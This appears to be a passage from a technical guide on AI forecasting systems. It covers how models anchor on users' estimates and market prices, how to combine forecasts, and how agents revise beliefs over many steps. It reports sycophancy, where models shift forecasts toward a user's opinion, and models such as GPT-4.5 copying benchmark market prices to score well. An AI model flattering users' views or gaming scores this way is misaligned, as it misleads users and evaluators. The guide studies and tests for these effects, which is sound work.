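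Averages can hide whether a system is simply repeating the user's probability. If it repeats the user's 70% in half its runs and gives its own 30% in the rest, the average is 50% and the weight on advice is 0.5, the same as if it had answered 50% every time. A tester should therefore look at the individual answers as well as their average.

A user's opinion can also be evidence, so a change towards it does not prove sycophancy. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) therefore asked for each probability in three ways. One prompt mentioned no opinion, another said that a named third person believed the outcome would occur, and the last said that the user believed it. The paper measured sycophancy as how much further the probability moved when the belief was the user's than when it was the third person's. The tasks included predicting how an unfinished conversation would end and judging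 morality and cultural acceptability.

The table applies the average changes in log odds to a forecast that starts at 20%.

| Model | After a third person's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.7% | 27.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.6% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.8% | 30.2% |

GPT-4o mini responded to almost any opinion, while Llama responded only to the user's. Removing the words "I think" would therefore help much more with Llama than with GPT-4o mini. Some of the extra movement toward the user's opinion is justified if the user knows more than the third person, as an official at the treaty talks would.

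Atwell and colleagues also measured departures from Bayesian updating. They asked each model for its prior and for the probability of the evidence if the outcome occurred and if it did not, then used Bayes' rule to find the answer these three figures imply. A push towards the user's view increased the error when a model's answer was already too high, and usually reduced it when the answer was too low. The increase follows from arithmetic, since raising a forecast that is already too high must make it worse. But the result shows that a sycophantic system can seem to improve when it is under-updating.

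The calculated answers are uncertain. Even when the prompt contained no opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5's answers typically differed by 27 points from the ones calculated from its own figures. The error may be in its estimates of the evidence rather than in its final forecast.

Training can reduce sycophancy without making a model independent of other people's opinions. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on its most Bayesian answers. Afterward, the model's extra shift toward an opinion when it came from the user rather than a third person fell from 1.16 to 0.12 in log odds, but its shift toward a third person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. The model still deferred to the user, though less than before, and mainly because it now deferred to opinions in general.

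### Claims of expertise

Users often say how much they know, and models respond to such claims. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions and told them that up to nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was right half the time, whichever group it was attributed to. On reading questions, the models followed a wrong answer 36.5% of the time when it was attributed to nine experts, compared with 16% when it was attributed to nine language models. Friends had about the same effect as language models.

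Giving experts extra weight is reasonable. In Llama 3.3 70B, a wrong answer from nine experts multiplied the odds the model gave that answer by about 2,900. Nine independent experts who are each right 71% of the time would justify that increase. But users can falsely claim to be experts, and experts who have read the same report are not independent.

A model may not use what it knows about a source, even when the source is named. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models numerical questions, told them a named news site's answer, and asked again. When a more reliable and a less reliable site made the same claim, the models moved further for the more reliable one only 51% to 52% of the time. Newer and larger models were no better at this. However, when GPT-5 was right and the claim was wrong, it kept its answer 92% of the time,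 compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Asking the models to rate the source before updating helped a little. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with published reliability scores and 0.46 with the size of their updates. But the updates still had a correlation of only 0.09 with the published scores. Errors in rating the source and in applying the rating compounded each other.

A technical explanation can also give a number too much influence. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models workplace chats in which one of four sources disagreed with the rest about a figure such as customer retention. They measured that source's influence with an index based on weight on advice. A bare claim had little influence, but a claim with a plausible method had a great deal. Adding impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too narrow for the sample, increased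 the influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompts to check the statistics make models sceptical of good and bad sources alike. But in their results for GPT-5.4, a checklist naming the exact tests to perform lowered the weight on impossible statistics from 0.48 to 0.26, and on valid ones only from 0.58 to 0.54. However, the checklist specified which flaws to look for, and a general instruction to check that the numbers were consistent lowered both weights by similar amounts.

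Checking a user's explanation in a separate model call may work better. When the models reviewed a claim on its own, they identified the impossible margin of error at least 95% of the time. But they found an impossible significance level in at most 23% of reviews, and they also criticised every valid claim. The check should therefore look for specific errors, because general criticism does not distinguish a bad explanation from a good one.

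### Prompts against anchoring and prompts for Bayesian reasoning

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 prompts on 100 ForecastBench questions, using four models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A prompt that warned against anchoring changed the Brier score by 0.001, a difference well within chance. The questions contained no number planted as an anchor, so this result does not show whether the warning would stop a model from anchoring on a probability suggested by a user.

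Prompting models to use Bayesian reasoning worsened the Brier score by 0.030, a large loss when their average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23. The resulting forecasts were an average of 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain prompt. The models may have invented likelihood ratios that were too strong, although the experiment did not test this. In a second study, which added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, prompting models to give odds under several imagined conditions worsened the score by 0.023.

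Ashkinaze and colleagues found a similar problem when they told models to combine their prior with the new claim in a Bayesian way. The models became more sensitive to the reliability of the source, but they updated too much and abandoned correct answers more often. Mentioning Bayes' rule in a prompt does not give the model the likelihood ratio, so a developer should test such a prompt before using it.

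Telling a model to ignore information can also make it overcorrect. In Jhang's hindsight experiment, models learned how an everyday situation had turned out and then had to predict the outcome from the situation alone. When told to ignore the outcome, gpt-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave it a lower average probability than when they hadn't seen it. The cause is unclear, and a known outcome is different from a user's guess. Still, a developer who wants a forecast unaffected by the user's number should leave that number out of the model's input.

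### A test for a forecasting system

A developer can measure these effects by running each question in seven versions. One has no number, and the other six combine a low or a high number with one of three labels:

- **Random:** "A random-number generator produced 70. Is the chance higher or lower than 70%?"
- **Lay guess:** "Someone with no special knowledge of this guesses 70%."
- **Expert estimate:** "An analyst who has followed these talks for years estimates 70%."

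The low number should be below the forecast made without a number, and the high number above it, each by at least 20 points where possible. Every version should use the same saved articles, and its forecast should be the average of at least five runs. The table shows invented results for a question with a low number of 10%, a high number of 70%, and a forecast of 30% without a number.

| Label | Forecast after 10% | Forecast after 70% | Anchoring index |
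|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29% | 33% | 0.07 |
| Lay guess | 27% | 39% | 0.20 |
| Expert estimate | 20% | 54% | 0.57 |

For the random label, the index should be close to zero, and any clear effect is a fault. For the other labels, the test shows whether the system distinguishes between sources but not whether 0.57 is the right weight for an expert. Finding the right weight requires real advisers and resolved questions. The developer should also calculate the weight separately for low and high numbers, because a system that moves only upwards can have the same index as one that moves both ways.

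To measure sycophancy, the developer can repeat the lay and expert versions of the test with the user as the source, as in "I have no special knowledge of this, but I'd guess 70%". The developer can also state the number three times instead of once to measure the effect of repetition. Jhang cites work by Schuster and colleagues in which models preferred institutional sources until a less credible source repeated its claim.

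Finally, the developer should rerun a sample of questions with live search. A model that has seen the user's 70% may search for reasons to support it, and a test that uses saved articles would not show that effect.

### Three ways to use the number

The simplest protection is to forecast before the model sees the suggestion. The system removes the user's estimate from the question, runs the search and the forecast, and saves the result. This prevents anchoring and sycophancy in that forecast, and gives the developer an initial value for calculating the weight on advice. It adds little computation if the system would have made the forecast anyway. But if the process stops there, the system loses whatever the user knows. If the model then sees its saved forecast and the suggestion together, it may defer to the user or stick to its own earlier answer.

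Alternatively, the system can show the model the number with the user's track record, for example "Brier score 0.14 on 80 resolved questions, where this system scored 0.17". A track record is a better reason to trust the user than a claim of expertise. But models made weak use of source reliability in the experiment with news sites, which suggests that the model may not weight the user's number sensibly. Labeling the source as a human or an algorithm can also matter, even when their records are equal. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models expressed more trust in human experts, yet chose an algorithm more often when both had performed equally well.

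A formula outside the model avoids these problems because the model never sees the suggestion:

combined log odds = (1 − *w*) × system's log odds + *w* × user's log odds

If the user's suggestion has a weight *w* of 0.2, a system forecast of 30% and a suggestion of 70% give a combined forecast of 38%. The developer can estimate *w* from resolved questions, as with the rescaling factor described earlier. Few users will have enough resolved forecasts for a personal weight, so the developer can estimate one for each group of users with similar records. For unknown users, *w* should be zero.

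The formula gives a user the same weight on every question, even when the user has just learned something important. It also fails to combine independent evidence, as does the median of single-article forecasts described earlier. If the system reaches 43% from public news and the user reaches 43% from a separate private report, any average of the two is still 43%.

For most systems, the best starting point is to forecast without the user's number, ask for the reason behind it, and give the model the reason but not the number as evidence. The system should label the reason as an unconfirmed claim until it finds support. It should apply the formula only when the user's record justifies a weight above zero and the reason has not already changed the forecast, since using both would count the same information twice. When it applies the formula, it should show both results, such as "30% from the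 evidence, 38% including your estimate", so that the user does not mistake their own opinion for independent confirmation.

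## Using the crowd's forecast or the market price

Crowd forecasts have a long public record, so they usually deserve far more weight than one user's guess. On busy markets they are more accurate than most AI systems. But they are hard to combine with news, because the crowd has usually read the same articles as the system.

### Counting an article twice

Suppose a market gives the treaty a 12.5% chance. The report of extended talks has a likelihood ratio of 3, so traders correctly move the price to 30% when it appears. A system then looks up the price, reads the report and treats the report as new evidence. It multiplies the odds of 30 to 70 by 3 and forecasts 56%.

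If the true probability is 30%, that answer has an expected Brier score of 0.279. Repeating the price would score 0.210, and answering 50% without reading anything would score 0.250.

If the price is older than the report, the same multiplication is correct and moves the forecast from 12.5% to 30%. If trading is slow and the price has only reached 20%, the information not yet reflected in the price has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. The system therefore needs the time of the price and the time each fact became public. An article's date is not enough, because an article published today may report last week's events.

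Busy markets can absorb news quickly. *AIA Forecaster* describes a market on whether xAI would release its Grok 4 model before the end of 2025. On 27 June, Elon Musk announced that the release would come just after 4 July, and the price jumped to between 95% and 99%. After that, a forecasting system needed a large update for the announcement only if it was still using the old price.

### Showing models the human median

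*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) includes an early test of how models use a crowd forecast. The test used 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast each question three times. After each forecast, the researchers told the model the human forecasters' median and asked it to revise its answer if appropriate. The prompt warned that single forecasters rarely beat a crowd, but that crowds are sometimes wrong.

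| Model | Brier score before | After seeing the median | Simple average of first forecast and median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Both models changed their forecasts more when they started further from the median. The correlation between the initial gap and the size of the change was 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for Claude 2. These correlations don't show what fraction of the gap the models closed, so their weight on advice remains unknown.

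Simple averaging, which gives the crowd a weight of 0.5 on every question, did better than letting the models choose the weight. The difference was statistically significant for both models, but the test counted three runs of the same question as separate observations, which overstates the strength of the evidence.

The experiment was also an easy case because the models could not search for news. Schoenegger and colleagues collected the median after the human forecasters had been able to see the crowd's view and revise their own, so the median reflected news that the models had no other way of learning. Systems that search for themselves have a harder problem, because they can find an article whose news is already reflected in the median and count it twice.

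### Supplying the price on ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested models with and without the freeze value, which is the crowd forecast for a market question, recorded on the day the benchmark creates its question set. Providing the freeze value improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Brier score on 76 market questions from 0.133 to 0.107. Repeating the freeze value would have scored about 0.096, according to *AIA Forecaster*, so the model would have done better by copying it.

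Providing news along with the market price made the forecasts worse. The table shows scores on a larger set of market questions, including some about combinations of two events.

| Model | Price only | Price and news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.069 | 0.084 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.078 | 0.101 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.106 | 0.111 |

Double counting would produce this pattern, but so would irrelevant search results. The scoring may also have contributed, because it favours forecasts that stay near the market price. Until a market question resolves, ForecastBench scores a forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's latest forecast. If the price goes from 30% to 35%, a copy of the old price scores 0.0025, while a forecast of 45% does worse, scoring 0.01, even if the event later happens.

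*AIA Forecaster* reports results for four versions of its system on the 76 market questions. A better search, which let the model choose its own queries and follow up on what it found, changed the result.

| Version | Price withheld | Price given |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

Seeing the price improved the model's score by 11% to 12%, with or without search. Without search, the model still did worse than the price alone, but with search it did better than the price even when it wasn't shown the price. Some of that lead may come from the model having more recent news, because ForecastBench's prices are typically ten days old by the time forecasts are due. The sample is also small.

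Some models copy the price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. Staying this close to the price was enough to put it ahead of all the other models on market questions in October 2025, including several newer ones.

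Copying market prices also hid how fast models were improving. The best models' Brier scores on market questions fell by 0.015 a year when the prompt included prices and by 0.036 a year when it did not. ForecastBench now keeps a separate leaderboard for models that receive no prices.

Copying a ten-day-old price is a poor choice even as a way to score well, since an entrant could look up the current one. Under the benchmark's original rules, an entrant could do better than that by not answering, because Karger and colleagues filled in missing market forecasts with the crowd forecast on the due date, which was more recent than the one in the prompt.

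### A baseline with no language model

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* compares forecasting systems with a baseline that uses no language model. For market questions, the baseline repeats the supplied price. For dataset questions, it gives the base rate for that type of question, such as 99% that a swimmer will still hold a world record or 58% that a share price will rise.

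On 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025, this baseline scored 69.9 on the Brier Index, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. The 69.9 is the average of its scores on market questions (81.5, or a Brier score of 0.034) and dataset questions (58.3, or a Brier score of 0.174).

The paper compares its own agent, BLF, with three search-based systems from the top of the leaderboard on 20 April 2026. All four used the price. The table shows how many points each scored above or below the baseline on the same questions.

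| System | Market questions | Dataset questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLF | +2.3 | +4.5 | +3.4 |
| Cassi | +0.5 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −1.9 | +4.7 | +1.4 |
| Foresight-32B | −0.6 | −2.3 | −1.5 |

Only BLF beat the baseline overall by a statistically significant margin. BLF and Grok were both significantly better than the baseline on dataset questions, which have no market price. No system differed significantly from the market price on market questions, but with at most 200 of these questions per system, the test could easily miss a real advantage of two points.

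These scores are not comparable with those on the August 2026 leaderboard described earlier, where repeating the price would score 70.93 on market questions, because the questions differ and the leaderboard adjusts for their difficulty. Both comparisons still support scoring the price alone on exactly the questions the system answered.

### How much a model adds to a busy market

Combining a system's forecast with the market price can be more accurate than the market price alone, even if the system is less accurate than the market, as long as the two make different mistakes. *AIA Forecaster* tested this on 322 markets about politics, economics and technology, with forecasts on five dates for each. It left out markets that were open for less than a week or had fewer than 5,000 contracts traded. The system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111, where lower is better.

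The researchers then used a regression to find the weighted average of the system's forecast and the market price that had the best Brier score. The best weights were 0.33 for the system and 0.67 for the price, which gave a score of 0.106. With these weights, a system forecast of 50% and a price of 30% average to about 37%. The 95% confidence interval for the system's weight is 0.12 to 0.47, but it may be too narrow because the five forecasts for each market share one outcome.

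The best weight depends on only three numbers, which any developer can calculate from resolved questions:

best weight on system = ½ − (system's Brier score − price's Brier score) / (2 × *D*)

Here *D* is the average squared difference between the system's forecast and the price. If the formula gives a negative number, the best weight is zero. Mixing improves on the price by *D* times the square of the weight.

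In this case, a weight of 0.33 and a score difference of 0.015 imply that *D* is about 0.045, which corresponds to a typical disagreement of 21 points. The expected improvement is then 0.005, which matches the reported result. In a live test on 1,750 open markets in August 2025, the system's forecasts typically differed from the price by a similar amount, about 23 points.

The formula also shows why copying the price adds no value. If a model repeats the price with a small random error, its Brier score is worse than the price's by exactly *D* on average, and its best weight is zero. A model with the same typical error would get a positive weight if it had found facts that the price didn't reflect.

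The same regression on ForecastBench's 76 market questions gave the system a weight of 0.87. This is weak evidence of what the system adds, because it was given the market price before it made those forecasts. Measuring its contribution requires forecasts made without the price.

### Accurate forecasts and skilled forecasters

Researchers disagree about whether staying close to the market price indicates skill. *AIA Forecaster* argues that a skilled forecaster is unlikely to differ much from market prices, so its live test used distance from the price to measure quality before the outcomes were known. The average squared distance was 0.052 with search and 0.091 without. The system was not given the prices, so a small distance was some evidence of skill. If it had seen them, it could have achieved a distance of zero by copying them.

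Bastani and colleagues object that copying the market price works because markets are accurate, but reveals little about a model's abilities. *AIA Forecaster* similarly warns that access to prices can hide differences between systems that matter when no price is available.

Both positions are right, for different users. Someone who asks about an event with an active market wants the most accurate forecast, and that may well be the market price. But the market's website already shows the price, so a system that copies it adds nothing. A company that wants to know whether a supplier will miss a delivery has no market to consult, and it can learn almost nothing about how the system will do on that question from a score earned with prices in the prompt.

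Models score much worse without market prices. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave models only the text of Polymarket questions, with no price and no search. On questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models from 2025 scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored about 0.216, so the models' forecasts contained only a little information about the individual questions.

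Traders usually have more recent news than a model without search, which makes a direct comparison unfair. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) therefore also compared 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with the market price at each model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. The models were still substantially less accurate than the market, so more recent news cannot explain the whole gap.

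### Testing what the system adds

A developer needs to test whether the system's forecast beats the price alone, and whether a weighted mix of the forecast and the price beats both.

1. Choose questions from busy markets that resolve after the model's training cutoff. Douven found that large commercial models' lead over small ones fell from 36% to 9% on questions that no model could have seen resolved.
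2. Save the price at the moment each forecast starts. A comparison with an older price rewards the system for reading newer news.
3. Make one forecast without the price and one with it, using the same articles.
4. Calculate the best weight for the forecast made without the price on half of the questions, and score the mix on the other half. Keep all forecasts on the same event in the same half.
5. Compare the Brier scores of the price, both forecasts and the mix.

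| Result | Sensible choice |
|---|---|
| Neither forecast nor the mix beats the price | Report the price |
| The mix beats the price and both forecasts | Report the mix |
| The forecast made with the price beats everything else | Put the price in the prompt |
| The forecast made without the price beats everything else | Check that the saved prices were current, then report that forecast |

A small sample often won't settle the question. With an improvement of 0.005 and disagreements like those found on the 322 markets, the expected gain reaches twice its standard error after roughly 350 independent questions. With fewer questions than that, the price is the safer choice for a busy market.

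### Three ways to use the price

Putting the price in the prompt is the simplest design, and it improved accuracy in both the 2024 and later ForecastBench experiments. The model can also reason about whether the price is out of date, for example because a court ruled after the last trade. However, the model may copy the price or double-count evidence that the price already reflects, and the developer can no longer tell what the system would have forecast without the price.

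A prompt that includes the price should give its date and time and the amount of trading. It should ask the model to list any relevant facts that became public after that time, and to depart from the price only because of those facts or a specific reason to think traders are wrong. No experiment described here tested this wording. More market data may not help much. BLF could look up 60 days of price history, but this did not appear to add anything to ordinary web search.

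A developer can withhold the market price from the model and use a formula to combine the price with the model's forecast afterwards. The developer can then measure what the model adds and change the weight without changing the prompt. In the human-median experiment, even an untuned average did better than the models' own revisions.

Search results can still reveal the market price to the forecasting system. *AIA Forecaster* blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets, but news articles also quote betting odds, so a filter should remove the passages that quote them too.

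As with a user's estimate, a fixed weight does not adjust for new information on a particular question, such as a decisive announcement that traders have missed. The developer can reduce this problem by estimating separate weights for busy and quiet markets, if enough questions of each kind have resolved.

A system can keep the market price out of its forecast and use it only to trigger a second check when the two differ widely. The check looks for four common causes: the market's resolution rules differ from the user's question, the price is out of date, the search missed an important article, or the model misread one. For this check, the model should be given a specific question to investigate, such as whether a court has ruled, but not the price.

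An alarm set to go off when the forecast differs from the market by 20 points would go off constantly for a system that typically differs by 23, and it would miss important disagreements about very unlikely events. Setting the threshold in log odds, so that it flags the largest tenth of past disagreements, avoids both problems. The developer should save and score the forecasts from before and after each check. If the checks nearly always move the forecast towards the price but don't improve accuracy, they are only a slower way of copying the market.

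For questions with a busy market, the best default is to withhold the price from the system, combine it with the system's forecast afterwards, and add the alarm. Withholding the price keeps a record of the system's own forecasts, which the developer needs to judge how the system will do on questions without a market. Putting the price in the prompt is reasonable if only accuracy on market questions matters and the test shows that this version performs better.

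### When the crowd is thin or out of date

A market price should get less weight when few people have traded on it. Researchers usually exclude thinly traded markets, but their minimums vary. *AIA Forecaster* required at least 5,000 traded contracts, and Douven required at least 75 traders. These minimums kept poor questions out of the experiments, but neither study tested whether prices become unreliable below them. A developer can test this by grouping resolved questions by trading volume and calculating the best weight for the system's forecast in each group.

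The gap between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell is another useful sign. If buyers offer 22 cents for a contract that pays a dollar and sellers ask 38, the midpoint is 30%, but the market is compatible with anything from 22% to 38%, so a system forecast of 36% does not contradict it. One person who wants to manipulate the forecast can also move the price cheaply in such a market.

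Whether a market price is out of date depends on what has happened since the last trade. A week-old price may still be good if nothing has happened, while an hour-old price is useless if the outcome was announced ten minutes ago. The system should compare the time of the last trade with the time of the latest important development. If the trade came first, the system can use the price as its prior and update on everything that has become public since. If the trade came later and the market is busy, the system should assume that the price already includes the news.

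## Revising a forecast over many steps

A system's last forecast raises the same problem as a market price, because it already reflects the news the system has read. If each morning's search returns the same report on the treaty talks and the system treats it as new, the forecast rises every day even though nothing has happened in the talks. An agent, a system that chooses and runs several searches before answering, can make the same mistake within a single forecast.

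A forecasting system can carry information from one step to the next in three main ways. The simplest is to keep every query, page and earlier thought in the model's input. The model can then recheck any detail, but the input grows long and accumulates repeated stories. In EvolveCast, small models did worse when they read all the accumulated headlines. In the second approach, the model keeps a short written record that includes a probability, and revises the record after each search. In the third, the model judges only how strong each piece of evidence is, and a formula updates the probability.

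### A written record of the forecast

Kevin Murphy tested all three in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*. His agent, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), works in a loop of up to ten steps. At each step the model reads the question and the history so far, then returns its next action and an updated record in a single reply. It can search the web, summarize pages already found, open a particular web address, request a data series, or submit a final forecast. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the history and starts the next step.

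The record contains a probability, a confidence level (low, medium or high), the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. The model must also explain in writing why its probability changed. It writes down each new probability directly, and no step applies Bayes' rule, despite the agent's name. BLF runs the whole loop five times per question and averages the results.

Murphy measured the record's effect by running the same loop with and without it on about 400 ForecastBench questions. The scores are on the Brier Index, where higher is better.

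| Model | Market questions, no record | Market questions, with record | Change on all questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9 | 84.2 | +3.0 | 1.95 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1 | 83.1 | +2.0 | 1.12 to 3.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4 | 79.8 | −0.4 | −0.86 to 0.002 |

The record helped both Gemini models, almost entirely on market questions, and made no clear difference to GPT-5.4. Without the record, all three models did worse than if they had repeated the market price in the prompt, which would have scored 81.5. The record also reduced the typical spread across the Gemini models' five runs on market questions from about 10 percentage points to 3. It may have helped because a model is less likely to overlook the price when it has to write down its probability at every step. Murphy doesn't know why the record helped, and points out that it may also have led to better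 search queries.

A record also protects against failed runs. In an earlier test with the model Kimi K2.5, 82% of runs on market questions submitted a forecast when they kept a record, but only 6% did without one. If a run failed, the program could use the last recorded probability, but without a record it counted the forecast as 50%. Murphy left this test out of his main results because it combined the effects of better forecasting and fewer failures.

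Once the record exists, the older text may be unnecessary. On 100 further questions, Murphy compared the full history with a short memory that held only the instructions, the latest record and the latest search result. On the 92 questions where every run finished, the short memory scored 75.1 and the full history 72.7. The 95% interval for the difference is −0.2 to 4.4, so the short memory may be no better but is unlikely to be much worse.

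### One run in detail

Another of Murphy's questions was whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July 2025. President Trump had ordered in January that the Gulf of Mexico be renamed. The site did not display the new name in time. One of BLF's five runs went as follows.

| Step | Probability | What the model had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | Nothing |
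| 1 | 5% | Attempts to rename places usually fail |
| 2 | 65% | Trump had signed the order, and Google Maps had changed its label |
| 3–9 | 65% | Inconclusive searches, then a sign that WorldAtlas uses static map images |
| 10 | 28% | No new search; static sites can take years to update |

The rise from 5% to 65% multiplies the odds by 35, but much of it corrected the previous step and was not an over-reaction to one page. The 5% came from a base rate for renaming attempts in general, which is a poor guide when a president has already signed the order. A move from the starting forecast of 50% to 65% needs a likelihood ratio of only 1.9. A tester who sees a large jump should therefore check the previous forecast as well as the article that prompted the jump.

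The forecast fell to 28% without any new article. Murphy attributes the drop to the model finally combining two clues it already had, both suggesting that someone would have to edit the site's maps by hand. A developer who attributed every change to the latest search result would miss this. They would also miss cases where the model's reasoning made a forecast worse without new evidence, so developers need to save the reasoning along with the articles.

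The other four runs overlooked the static maps. The average of all five was 57%, for a Brier score of 0.32, while the run in the table scored 0.08. Averaging still did better than picking a run at random, because of a simple identity:

Brier score of the average = average Brier score of the runs − variance of the runs

The runs had a standard deviation of about 20 points (a variance of about 0.04), so a typical single run scored about 0.36. Averaging removes the part of the error that differs between runs but not a mistake that most of them share. A model given all five lines of reasoning might have identified the point about static maps. But when Murphy had a model combine the runs this way, preliminary results on ForecastBench were worse than with a plain average.

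### Updating by formula

Murphy also tested a more literal use of Bayes' rule. After each search, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen. In a separate call, it rated how typical they would be if it were not. The program added 0.5 to each score, so that a zero could not produce an infinite ratio, and divided the first by the second. Scores of 8 and 4 give 8.5 / 4.5, or about 1.9, and the largest possible ratio is 21. These ratios stand in for likelihood ratios in the update:

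final log odds = starting log odds + *α* × sum of the log ratios

The tempering factor *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that weakens all the evidence by the same proportion. At 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, and at 0 the evidence has no effect.

Murphy applied the formula to the search results that BLF had already collected for 80 questions, so differences in searching cannot explain his findings. He tried several versions, which differed in how much context the model had when it scored the search results.

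| Method | Best *α* | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own revision (BLF) | – | 70.4 |
| Formula, with summarised results, earlier summaries and BLF's record | 0.35 | 65.7 |
| Formula, with full results and BLF's record | 0.35 | 64.9 |
| Formula, with full results only | 0.05 | 63.1 |
| Starting probability, no evidence | – | 63.1 |

The best version of the formula gained less than half as much from the evidence as the model's own revision did, and even that comparison favors the formula, because Murphy chose *α* on the same 80 questions. When the model saw only the search results, it was best to ignore its scores almost completely. Part of the gap may exist because the scoring used a cheaper model than most of the BLF experiments did. The scores also summarize the evidence crudely, since a batch of search results averaged about 7,600 characters, most of which would probably look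 equally typical whatever the outcome.

Asking the model directly for the log of the likelihood ratio did worse still. The answers were inflated and often had the wrong sign. This may be why telling models to reason in a Bayesian way made forecasts worse in earlier experiments.

### Tempering and repeated evidence

Adding up log ratios is correct only if each piece of evidence is new given the ones before it. Suppose a forecast starts at 10% and several articles repeat one report with a likelihood ratio of 2. The report should raise the forecast to 18%, however many articles repeat it. The table shows the forecasts that result from adding the log ratio once for each article.

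| Number of articles | Counted separately | Counted separately, *α* = 0.35 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 12% | 18% |
| 3 | 47% | 19% | 18% |
| 5 | 78% | 27% | 18% |
| 10 | 99% | 56% | 18% |

With five copies, tempering lowers the forecast from 78% to 27%, which removes most of the error. But the correct factor for *n* copies is 1/*n*, so a factor of 0.35 is about right only when each report appears three times, and a developer seldom knows *n* in advance. With a single article, tempering makes the system under-update. If the five articles described independent developments, tempering would lower a correct forecast of 78% to 27%.

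Grouping the copies before scoring them, as recommended earlier for news, is therefore better than tempering alone. Tempering with a factor closer to 1 can then correct for any overlap the grouping missed. Tempering also corrects for a model whose ratios are too strong, so the best value of *α* may be low even if the articles weren't repetitive. A developer can find out which problem a system has by inserting exact copies of one article and checking whether the forecast moves.

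### Attachment to an earlier answer

When a model keeps a record of its forecasts, its input includes its previous number at every step. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested how showing a model its earlier answer affects whether it changes that answer. Models including Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then received advice attributed to another language model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank. The researchers showed the model its first answer in half of the trials and hid it in the other half.

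Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. With contradictory advice, those rates were 39% and 85%. When the advice was blank and the first answer was visible, Gemma never changed its answer, and its confidence ended up 21 points too high. The blank advice gave it no new information, so showing Gemma its own answer was enough to raise its confidence.

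In another task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time but its own answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was not simply copying its earlier answers. A model can thus reject a bad earlier answer when the answer is easy to check, but a forecast of 40% can't be checked in this way.

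In the same experiment, Gemma overreacted to contradiction. Because the advice had a stated accuracy, Kumaran and colleagues could calculate the correct update with Bayes' rule. With the first answer hidden, contradictory advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as the correct update, on average, while supporting advice moved it about 1.1 times as far. If a model is 80% confident and a source that is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to 37%, and the model would switch to the other answer.

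A source that is right half the time on a two-way choice has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its advice carries no information. But when such a source disagreed with Gemma, Gemma changed its answer more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 77%.

Anchoring on an earlier answer and overreacting to opposing advice partly cancel out. When the advice contradicted Gemma's first answer and that answer was visible, its final confidence was about 9 points too high on average. With the answer hidden, it was 30 points too low. Hiding a system's previous forecast removes the anchoring but may make the system more likely to overreact to the next article that disagrees. A developer should therefore test both versions with supporting and opposing evidence before choosing one.

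Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep answers that were visible to them. All of these models are now old, and none of the questions concerned future events. The confidence figures come from the probabilities the network assigned to each answer, which can differ from the confidence a model states in words. Stated confidence reflects a model's commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is correct, according to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026). The "low, medium or high" in a record like BLF's is therefore a weak reason to keep an old forecast.

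### Training models to update

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models to revise their beliefs, whereas prompts and records leave the model itself unchanged. In their task, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, learns which one the user wanted, and tries again with new flights. Over five rounds, it should work out how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. There are only 624 possible users, so a program can calculate the exact Bayesian answer.

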